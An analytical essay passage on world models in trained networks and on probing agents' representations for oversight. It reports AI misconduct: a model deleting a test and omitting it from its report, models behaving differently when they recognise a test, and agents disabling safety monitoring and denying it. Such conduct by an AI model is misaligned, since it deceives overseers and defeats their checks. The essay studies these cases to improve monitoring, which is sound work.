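The model gave the third kind of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when nothing was copied. The design did not guarantee this result. Two other models with the same architecture differed only in their training data, yet one passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases while the other combined the information in all 512. A network can also have a shared channel and barely use it. In a different design, where one module could read all the facts, the network still answered 2,017 of 2,048 cases correctly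 with the broadcast to the modules switched off.

The experiment closest to Brooks's sense of "central" used one sender and three receivers, each with different information. Given the same copied message, all three receivers combined it correctly with their own information in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the message, so one representation was serving several purposes.

He and Wu also tried a simpler version on Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion weights. When they replaced the representation of a name that the model later had to look up in a table of codes, the number of combined answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. This shows that the model uses the name, but only for one purpose. Calling anything in Qwen2.5 a workspace would require evidence that one edit changes several different uses of the same content. *The Ignition Index* (2026) describes another requirement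 of the theory, called ignition, which is that a representation crosses a threshold and becomes available to all later processes. Information that only builds up gradually from layer to layer would not meet this requirement.

### Many local models

Li and colleagues suspected that general-purpose systems have only local world models, which work for some states of the world and not others. The way these systems learn makes this plausible. Keeping track of a chessboard helps a network predict the next move in a chess game, and keeping track of who has seen the murder weapon helps it predict a detective story. But neither helps with the other task, and combining the two would improve its predictions for very little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that people write only about the parts of the world they find worth describing, and that models trained on such text form incomplete, partly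 inconsistent representations of the world instead of a single complete one. Gurnee and Tegmark's figures are consistent with this. The same network, examined by the same method, scored 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure.

A local model may also be active only in certain contexts. Adding ten random tokens before a place name made Gurnee and Tegmark's probes noticeably less accurate. A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in the same book, gives a clearer example. Before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model represented words that could end it. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the second line changed. The model therefore uses this plan, but we would not expect to find such a plan when it is answering a factual question.

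In other domains, a model may rely mainly on heuristics. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus diagrams of pulley systems, written as drawing code, and asked how much each system multiplied the force on the rope. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys. They could usually tell a working system from one with its parts scattered at random, but not from one that was connected but transferred no force to the weight. The result illustrates how a rule of thumb can coexist with a rough grasp of structure. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how current models handle pulleys.

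If a general-purpose model contains many local models, the question "does it have a world model?" has no single answer. Researchers have to specify which part of the world, which tasks and which conditions they are asking about.

Tasks that combine domains can show whether local models are connected. Suppose a woman in a story flies from Lima to Tokyo, and the language model must later output what time it is where she is, how far she is from home and which language the street signs are in. If the answers depend on one record of her location, changing that record from Tokyo to Cairo should change all three. If only one changes, the language model probably has separate records, and its answers could contradict one another.

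An agent's world model may also be outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an agent built on a language model can keep and consult an explicit map, a file of notes or a simulation program. The network might then store very little about the agent's surroundings from one step to the next, and a researcher who examined only its activations could wrongly conclude that the agent has no world model.

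## Do learned models vindicate Brooks or refute him?

If trained networks contain many partial models of the world instead of a single complete one, Brooks could fairly reply that he had allowed for this. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) complained that critics had misread his other paper of that year, and denied having advocated "absolutely no representation of the world". He rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals. But he accepted that a robot could have partial models of the world, in whatever form suited its task, and that it might sometimes need to build and maintain a map for general navigation.

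That gives up the existence claim for some tasks, so finding a map inside a network does not by itself refute Brooks. The kind of map and how the network uses it also matter.

### Toto's map

Brooks's own example was Toto, a robot that wandered around offices and mapped them with a system written by his colleague Maja Matarić. Toto's lower layers followed walls and furniture, and another layer detected landmarks such as corridors. The map was a network of small, identical processors:

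1. When Toto came to a new landmark, a free processor claimed it and linked itself to the processors for neighbouring landmarks.
2. The processors kept track of Toto's location by comparing the detected landmarks with their own predictions, helped by a rough position estimate from a compass.
3. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the processor for that place. The excitation spread along the links and added up the distance.
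4. When the excitation reached the processor for Toto's current location, it supplied the direction of the shortest route. At the next landmark, the next processor did the same.

The Sokoban network also plans by spreading routes from one place to the next using local rules, although nobody designed it to. Unlike Toto's signal, activation strength in the Sokoban network does not measure the length of the route.

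Brooks concluded that robots could have predictions, plans and goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. He called Toto's map decentralized because no separate program built, maintained or consulted it. Yet Toto used the same map for every destination. His topics for future research also included the possibility that several behaviours "might want to share partial representations of the world". A partial map shared by a few behaviours would therefore not contradict him, but a single model that everything in the system consults would, because one of his design principles was to maintain no central model.

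### The case for vindication

Training produced a street map and an Othello board in networks whose engineers had built in neither. This is good evidence for the design claim, although the Sokoban network needed a memory laid out like its board. But the evidence comes from a method that Brooks doubted. He left out the model and designed the behaviours by hand. Of the four things he thought a robot might learn, his group had demonstrated three, including representations of the world that help in some task. The fourth was entirely new behaviours, which the group had failed to produce by simulated evolution. End-to-end training now routinely produces new behaviours, and sometimes representations along with them.

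The learned models are also partial, as Brooks expected. Partiality alone is weak support for his view, since every model leaves something out, including Shakey's. The support is stronger when the task explains what is missing. The blind navigation agents forget detours that don't help them reach the goal, and the Othello networks tend to confuse boards that allow the same moves. This fits Brooks's view that each part of a system extracts only what it needs. The taxi model trained on random walks fits less well, because its map covers nearly every intersection in Manhattan, although its task could take it to any of them.

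Finally, much of the computation consists of local rules. Othello-GPT has hundreds of units that each deal with a few particular tiles, which looks more like a collection of Brooks's simple processors than a program that contains the rules of Othello. But these units communicate in a way that the parts of his robots did not. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected soda cans, kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent one another no messages. For example, after one behaviour had driven Herbert up to a can, the arm began to move when its own controller detected that the wheels had stopped.

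Brooks described this as using the world as a communication medium. Othello-GPT cannot do this because it has no external board to observe. Instead, its units write their results to shared activations, where other units use them. Each unit follows local rules, but together they maintain the kind of internal record that Herbert did not keep.

### Central control

The philosopher Vincent Müller argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, first published in 2007, that representation was never the main issue. Any real robot has a body and a place in the world, so those parts of Brooks's programme don't set it apart. According to Müller, its distinctive feature is that it rejects central control.

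The argument depends on what counts as a representation. Smoke carries information about fire, and a grade of F represents failure to the people who use the grading system. A pattern of brain activity might represent heat on a fingertip because that is its function, even with no outside interpreter. Müller points out that a number stored in a traditional AI program looks like a representation because a programmer can read it, but this makes no difference to the machine. He concludes that, in the functional sense, traditional programs had no more representations than Brooks's robots. The programs differed from the robots in having models and plans at the centre.

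By this standard, most of the networks resemble Brooks's robots. The Sokoban network applies the same local update at every square, and nobody has found a part of it that compares complete plans and picks one. This is good evidence against a central planner in this network, but researchers have not looked as closely for one in larger systems. Müller also lists abilities that seem hard to achieve without central representational control, including memory, counterfactual thought and the use of language. Language models use language fluently although nobody designed a central controller for them, so either language doesn't need one or training has produced something that serves the same function.

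Müller's reading makes Brooks easier to defend, but it doesn't account for everything Brooks wrote. Brooks's doubts about connectionism were about representations, which a network can have with or without a central controller.

### The case for refutation

Brooks had no hope that representations would arise by themselves in connectionist networks, and he was wrong about that. When researchers edited a chess model's internal representation of the board, or the taxi model's internal representation of the taxi's position, the model's next move usually changed to match. These representations therefore affect behaviour in the way we would expect from their content.

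Training also reproduced some of the organization Brooks wanted to abolish. Brooks called the traditional design "sense-model-plan-act", because one stage builds a model of the world and later stages use it to decide what to do. Othello-GPT has a similar division by function. Its earlier layers compute the board state, and its later layers use that to find legal moves.

A network that runs its layers in sequence has to compute some things before others, so the order alone proves little. But training could have produced rules that mapped past moves directly to legal ones. The one-layer Othello networks seem to work roughly like that. The full-sized network is more accurate, and it uses its internal representation of the board. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

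None of this shows that competent behaviour always needs a world model. The taxi model trained on shortest routes did well with a poor internal map until researchers forced it to take detours, so the useful question is which tasks a system can do without a world model.

### Kirsh's limit

Kirsh (1991) addressed this question in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, and called such activity situation-determined. One example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player with a well-trained eye can tell from the pieces in view whether a piece fits, and a correctly placed piece never obstructs a later one, so the player can finish the puzzle without looking ahead.

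Sokoban is almost the opposite, because pushing a box onto the nearest target may look right and still make the level unsolvable. Kirsh predicted that control without representations would fail in situations like this, where a choice can have irreversible effects that the current view doesn't show. The table compares this prediction and four others by Kirsh with the closest results from trained networks.

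| Where Kirsh expected trouble | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that cannot be undone | Sokoban | The network forms plans and solves more levels with extra time to think |
| Events beyond the range of the senses | Blind navigation | The agent relies on a memory of about 1,000 steps |
| Recovering when a routine fails | Taxi detours | The large model with a good map completes 63% of the hardest trips, and those without one almost none |
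| Predicting other agents | Driving | The networks forecast other cars only slightly better than their raw input does |
| Applying a skill to a changed situation | Robot arms | Success falls sharply when someone moves the objects |

The first three results support Kirsh. The taxi result is especially close to his original argument that a system with no model of why its rules work can't respond flexibly when they fail. For example, a radio repairer who has tried all the standard fixes has to reason about the cause of the fault.

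The driving result favours Brooks, because the reward-trained policy drove better as its forecasts of other cars got worse. The robot-arm results support Kirsh's claim that transferring a skill is hard, but they don't show that these policies lack representations.

Kirsh underestimated how much a large collection of specific rules can do. A robot that grasped objects of every shape, weight and texture by looking up the right grip would need an enormously complex table, so Kirsh thought it more plausible that the robot would compute a solution from general properties. But training can fill in such a table without anyone writing the entries. Othello-GPT's rules for individual tiles look somewhat like such a table, although the network uses them to build a representation of the board.

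Kirsh's main thesis was that intelligent systems need concepts, which is a stronger claim than that they need representations. An agent with the concept "red" can apply it to both apples and paint, and can think about a red apple that isn't there. Kirsh allowed that a system might do this without internal symbols, so a neural network's distributed representations would not rule out its having concepts.

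Most of the small networks show little sign of concepts in this sense. Othello-GPT seems to have no general rule for flipping discs, and Park's geography network did not always put new cities on its existing map. Language models are better candidates because they use similar activations for the same meaning in different languages. So far, the evidence supports Kirsh's argument about the limits of sensing more than the argument about concepts.

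### Was the claim meant for these tasks?

Allen could measure its distance from a wall whenever it needed to. Sensing is not enough if the same observation calls for different actions at different times. Suppose a robot passes the same doorway on its way out and on its way home, and has to turn left the first time and right the second. A policy that depends only on the current observation o,

a = π(o)

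must choose the same turn both times. The robot needs a second quantity m that differs between the two trips:

a = π(o, m)

This quantity can be simpler than a map. Herbert needed only one bit of information, which it stored in the position of its fingers. Brooks explains that its navigation rules depended on how far apart the fingers were, so it followed one set with an empty hand and another when holding a can. Carefully chosen rules led it back the way it had come with reasonable reliability.

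The blind navigation agent needs much more, because any wall it has bumped into might matter later and it can't see the wall. Othello-GPT's input contains all the information it needs, but the network has to compute the board from that input. The Sokoban agent has to predict what will happen next.

Brooks arguably never meant his claim to cover such tasks. His stated goal was to build mobile robots for ordinary surroundings, where sensors keep providing fresh information. A system that reads lists of moves has no body and no surroundings to sense.

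Brooks did not limit himself in this way, however. He thought his approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and he called the matter an empirical question. He was replying to readers who had suggested that he exaggerated on purpose and knew that robots would also need traditional reasoning, which he denied. His reply counts against reading the word "bulkiest" in his other paper as an exemption for language and problem solving. But he had written that paper by 1987, so he may have become more ambitious by the time he replied.

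Games and language are therefore fair tests of Brooks's rejection of central models and explicit reasoning. Counting every partial map against him is less fair, because he accepted such maps when a task required them.

### Only in the eye of the observer?

Brooks also believed that representations exist only for observers. The robot Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither, and Brooks concluded that observers very easily attribute more internal structure to a system than it has.

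Interventions can expose such mistakes. An investigator looking for Herbert's map would have found no lasting internal state to edit, and could have switched the robot from searching to going home just by changing the gap between its fingers. By contrast, researchers could redirect the taxi model by editing its internal position. The success of those edits did not depend on Beckmann and colleagues' choice to describe the activations as a street map.

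A defender of Brooks can still object that experimenters chose the terms used to describe the network's internal states. Edits to Othello-GPT worked whether researchers labelled the discs by colour or by owner, and researchers needed a real map of Manhattan to find the taxi model's map. The labels were the researchers' choice, but both sets describe the same discs on the same tiles, and a description that got the discs wrong would have predicted the wrong moves.

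The defender can also point out that the experimenter chose the edit. An edit may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own, and we may learn little from its response about how it normally works. Controls with random edits reduce this worry but don't remove it. It would help to show that the network's own errors have the same effect, so that when it mistakes one corner for another, it makes the move that suits the wrong corner. Beckmann and colleagues found some evidence of this in the taxi model's illegal moves, but many of those moves came from a more general breakdown.

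A harder objection is that Allen would pass the same test. If an engineer added a false sonar echo on Allen's left, the robot would move to the right, as we would expect if the signal represented an obstacle on the left. Yet Brooks denied that the numbers passing between Allen's processors were representations. Kirsh noticed the problem in 1991. Brooks's robots were full of signals that varied with features of the world, and if that is enough for representation, Brooks accepted representations too.

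Philosophical theories of representation don't clearly separate the two cases either. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) argues that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and functional theories. The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on choosing one theory, but some of these conditions are loose enough that Allen might meet them too.

Allen probably had very simple representations, and Brooks could say that he had only rejected richer ones. But the networks do have richer ones, because they represent things that their current input does not show directly, such as the colour of a disc that has flipped several times. Allen's numbers only described what its sonar was detecting at that moment. The observer objection therefore fails as a general claim about trained networks, though it is still a good reason to distrust a probe without an intervention.

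### What Brooks says now

Brooks is still sceptical about what language models learn. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he writes that they can only predict likely next words, and he criticizes the widespread belief that "an emergent system within the learned weights" must be able to reason and judge. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says that they have learned "not facts about the world" but a probability distribution over next words. He recalls asking ChatGPT for help with a compiler and getting detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist.

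In another remark, which sounds more generous, Brooks writes that, "miraculously", language models "seem to be able to infer a representation of some sort" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). "Miraculously" may be ironic, since the passage belongs to a discussion of magical thinking about AI, but the remark does suggest that he no longer rules out learned representations.

Brooks describes the training target correctly, but it doesn't follow that a network trained to predict the next item learns nothing about the world. The taxi models were also trained only to predict the next item, and the one trained on random walks learned a good map, while those trained on shortest routes learned poor ones. Prediction can therefore lead to a model of the world but doesn't guarantee one. The invented library functions are evidence that a model's knowledge was unreliable in one area, but not that it had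 none.

Brooks also criticizes people who hope to build world models by training agents on video games. A game already contains a coded model of its world, so he considers it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars extracting one by machine learning. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to obtain a model of the game, but it doesn't apply to experiments on Othello or Sokoban, where researchers choose a game with known rules so they can check what a network has learned.

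Brooks's views on robots have moved closer to Kirsh's. In September 2025, he argued that a policy that maps current sensor readings directly to an action will probably not be enough for human dexterity. People seem to follow a plan when they handle objects, and they use touch to adjust how they carry it out. A robot would have to learn both to plan and to adjust. He suggests that a finite state machine, the kind of device he built his early robots from, might represent the plan.

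In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks adds that robots caring for vulnerable people will need an ongoing understanding of the world, including what is the same as yesterday, what has changed and what is likely to change today. Much of that information is not available to the senses at any one moment, so such a robot would need a lasting model of its surroundings, whether engineers designed it or training produced it.

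## What the answer changes for predicting and inspecting agents

The people responsible for a care robot need to forecast what it will do in an unfamiliar home, find out why it did something harmful, and get a warning before it does so again. All of this is easier if the robot acts through a lasting model of its surroundings that people can read. But a readable model that does not guide the robot's actions could mislead them.

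### Forecasting new situations

If an agent acts through a model of its situation, someone who can read that model may be able to predict what the agent will do in untested cases. Beckmann and colleagues could read the exact set of legal moves from 99.4% of the intersection patterns in the Manhattan taxi model trained on random walks. An investigator could therefore list the turns the model is likely to choose from at almost any corner without running a ride there.

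Predicting a whole route takes more than the map. Beckmann and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that shifts the model between wandering at random and heading straight for the destination. Two taxis with the same map, position and destination would take different routes if they differed in this setting. A forecaster needs to know the map, position, destination and setting, and when the model is likely to lose track of its position, as it does on long rides far from the destination.

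An agent that runs on many local rules has to be tested case by case. If it completes 3,000 test trips without an error, its failure rate is probably below about 0.1%, but only for trips like the ones tested. The rate may not hold in unusual cases, since an adversary could make even the very accurate chess models break the rules.

The situation a language model represents can include the test itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which two of Anthropic's models were tempted to take a shortcut instead of solving a task properly. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark on agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but it suggests that predicting Fable 5.2's behaviour in real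 use requires knowing whether it represents its situation as a test.

### Three causes of the same bad action

Suppose a hospital robot carrying medicine drives down a corridor that is closed because the floor is wet. It could have done so for at least three reasons:

- It had a wrong picture. A trolley hid the sign, so the robot represented the corridor as open.
- It had the right picture but did not use it. The robot represented the corridor as closed, but a learned habit of turning left at the lift determined its route.
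- It had a different aim. Training rewarded fast deliveries and never penalized driving on wet floors. The robot represented the corridor as closed and took it for that reason, since closed corridors are empty.

An investigator can distinguish these by reading the robot's representation of the corridor and then editing it.

| Cause | Probe reads | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture | Open | Change to "closed" | The robot takes another corridor |
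| Right picture, not used | Closed | Change to "open" | No change |
| Different aim | Closed | Change to "open" | The robot takes another corridor, to avoid people |

The probe can identify a wrong picture, but only the edit can distinguish an unused picture from a different aim, and even the edit may not be enough. A robot trained purely for speed might ignore closures, so changing "closed" to "open" would have no effect, just as it would have none on a robot that follows a habit. The investigator could instead edit how long the corridor appears to be. A robot that aims for speed should switch to whichever route now seems shorter, while one that follows a habit should still turn left. The distinction matters for the repair because improving the sensors won't fix a robot that was trained on a bad reward.

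Similar patterns appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical report on the model. Anthropic used a second network to turn the model's activations into short written descriptions, and had another copy of Claude look for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

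In some cases, the model took a consequential action that the user had not requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. This looks like a wrong picture of what the user wanted. In others, its activations represented an action as against the rules, but the model described the action as routine. This rules out a wrong picture of the rules but fits both of the other causes. In a third group, the model acted as if a hidden grader were checking its work, which suggests an aim other than helping the user. Anthropic does not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment. The analysis involved reading the activations but not editing them, so it cannot establish which representation caused the action.

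The Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026) describes a case with the same gap. Anthropic had instructed the model to make five failing software tests pass without modifying the test files. The model broke another test with its fix, so it deleted that test and did not mention the deletion in its report. It never wrote about grading, but descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens. Anthropic did not test whether this representation of a grader influenced the deletion. A good test would be to remove the representation and rerun the task.

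Agents sometimes break an instruction because their model of the situation no longer includes it, even though their goals may be ordinary. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

### Warnings before a driving failure

Unlike a diagnosis, a warning doesn't have to explain why something will go wrong, so it can be based on information that the network itself doesn't use.

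In October 2026, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested such a warning on three driving networks called DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Each network keeps separate sets of activations for other road users, for its own vehicle's plan and for the road layout. The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained a linear probe for each set, which gives every item in it a risk score ℓ. They then combined the scores of all N items:

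risk = σ(log((e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + … + e^ℓ_N)/N))

The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This formula keeps many harmless items from averaging out one dangerous one. If 99 items score 0 and one pedestrian scores 6, the plain average is 0.06, which gives a risk of about 0.51. The formula gives about 0.83.

Liang and colleagues ran the networks on 220 simulated routes, using 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for the final test. They labelled a video frame dangerous if the vehicle would crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. They set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of safe frames.

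| Network | Dangerous frames flagged | Failures with at least one warning | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

The average lead time counts each missed failure as zero. For failures the probe caught, the warning came roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead.

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but the simulator produces 20 frames per second. If the probe scored every frame, it would raise a false alarm on about one frame per second of safe driving, though these would probably come in bursts. The rate also makes the share of failures caught hard to interpret. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames independently at random would give at least one warning in the two seconds before a failure in

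1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

of cases. Real alarms tend to persist from frame to frame, so this is an extreme comparison. Still, one of the monitors that Liang and colleagues used for comparison ranked DriveTransformer's frames no better than chance and nevertheless "caught" 32.0% of its failures. The share of dangerous frames flagged is better evidence, since chance would give only 5%.

The probe also ranked frames better than the other monitors did. On DriveTransformer, it gave a randomly chosen dangerous frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one 83.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a simpler monitor that measured how much the vehicle's recent plans and controls fluctuated. But the simpler monitor caught slightly more failures (50.5%), so reading the activations mainly gave earlier warnings on this network, and only by 0.07 seconds on average.

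Most of the useful information came from the vehicle's own plan. On 220 new routes, removing the plan's activations from the DriveTransformer probe reduced the share of failures it caught from 68.1% to 41.1%. Removing the activations for other road users reduced it to 63.1%, and removing those for the road layout hardly changed it. This fits the earlier finding that driving policies represent their own future path much better than the paths of other cars, and that a colliding car stands out only about a second before the crash.

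With thresholds fixed in advance, the probes still caught 69% to 72% of failures on the new routes, with false-alarm rates between 2.7% and 6.4%. On 20 routes from another benchmark, they caught 50% to 68%. Both sets of routes used the same simulator, so these results do not show how well the warnings would work on real roads.

### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

Developers of language models want to know when a model recognizes a safety test, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. According to Fortune (2025), the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often recognized tests. Anthropic also edited activations related to this awareness in experiments that Tim Hua discussed at the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios because the model had often written that they looked like tests.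 In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it expected the model to be aware of this even when the model didn't mention it, which Anthropic inferred from what the model did write.

Researchers can use a probe to look for the unwritten part. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which is similar to the averaging that located the taxi in Manhattan. The method subtracts the average activations in real-use contexts from the average in test contexts, which gives a direction. The further a new prompt's activations lie in that direction, the more they resemble those in tests.

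For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined a probe of this kind with verbal descriptions of the activations. After removing conversations whose scenarios or instructions mentioned testing, it found that 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unstated in its output, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In everyday coding work at Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed such awareness. The difference suggests that the readings track something about the situation, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions.

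Anthropic also suppressed three related representations in an earlier version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Random edits had smaller or no clear effects, so the model seems to use these representations to some extent. Its audit results may therefore slightly overstate how safely it behaves when it does not recognize a test. Even with the representations suppressed, it behaved better than two earlier, unedited models.

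Newer models show more evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 card's figure of 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A transcript counts towards the 43% only if the readings connect the awareness to a choice the model made. The 7.6% for Mythos Preview is not comparable with these figures because it counts single turns and comes from a different method.

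Cheema objects that the card does not estimate how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious from the cases Anthropic describes in the September card. In some, Mythos 5.1 represented the situation as a test and behaved well, while in others it represented the situation as a test of whether it would refuse, but complied anyway.

### Designed models are easier to read

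Engineers can read the contents of a designed model without having to search for them. Shakey's engineers could compare the robot's description of the rooms with the actual rooms, and an error in the description could lead directly to a bad plan.

This link is weaker when a designed model feeds a learned network, because the network may rely on other information. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which driving planners scored well on standard benchmarks using only their own vehicle's state, mainly because most recorded driving is straight and uneventful. A screen in such a car could show every pedestrian correctly even if the pedestrians had no effect on the steering.

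The networks in Liang and colleagues' study are partly designed in this sense. Engineers decided where the activations for road users and road layout would go, so the researchers knew where to put their probes. To find out whether the steering depends on those activations, they would have to delete a pedestrian from the network's representation and see whether the car still brakes. Testing a learned model requires the same kind of edit.

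Engineers can make an agent use a designed world model by giving the part that chooses actions no other source of information. People can then read the model's contents and know that the agent uses them, but the agent can respond only to what its designers thought to describe. This was one of Brooks's original objections to designed models.

The reasoning that language models write before they act is also easy to read, but it may not drive their behaviour. In some of the September transcripts, Mythos 5.1 discussed at length whether to take a harmful action, though Anthropic's readings suggest that it had already decided to take it before the discussion began.

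### What readings can miss

A probe recovers only what someone trained it to recover. A probe for closed corridors would not reveal that the hospital robot represents a patient on the floor as a piece of furniture. Descriptions in words allow a broader search, but they come from another network, which may leave things out or make up something plausible. For the deleted test, Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder. It had a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbal descriptions and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for graders. Anthropic may well be right, but this is hard to confirm without an edit.

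Probes can also learn the wrong feature and fail when conditions change. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes trained to distinguish tests from real use and found that they had learned to recognize the format of the prompt. The probes classified more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when they were written like a benchmark, and missed tests written in a casual style.

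*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes on four benchmarks, using a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe had a median score of 0.661. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so a developer who tested it only on that benchmark would have been far too confident in it. A method that works on one model may also fail on another. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the same method worked on five models but was near chance in most layers of a sixth. These failures are especially worrying for a warning system, because the most dangerous situations are often unlike anything in its training data.

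An incident in October 2026 shows that developers still cannot always explain their agents' behavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.

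Any of the three causes could explain this. The agents may have represented the change as permitted. They may have represented it as forbidden, but this didn't affect what they did. Or weakening the monitoring may have served some aim that training had rewarded. The denial is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have had a false record of its own actions or an accurate one that it contradicted.

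To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the agents' activations from just before the change and a probe for permission that works on real coding sessions. They would also have to rerun the sessions with the agents' representation of permission edited, to see whether the agents still weakened the monitoring. Asking the agents would be unreliable, because one had already given a false account.
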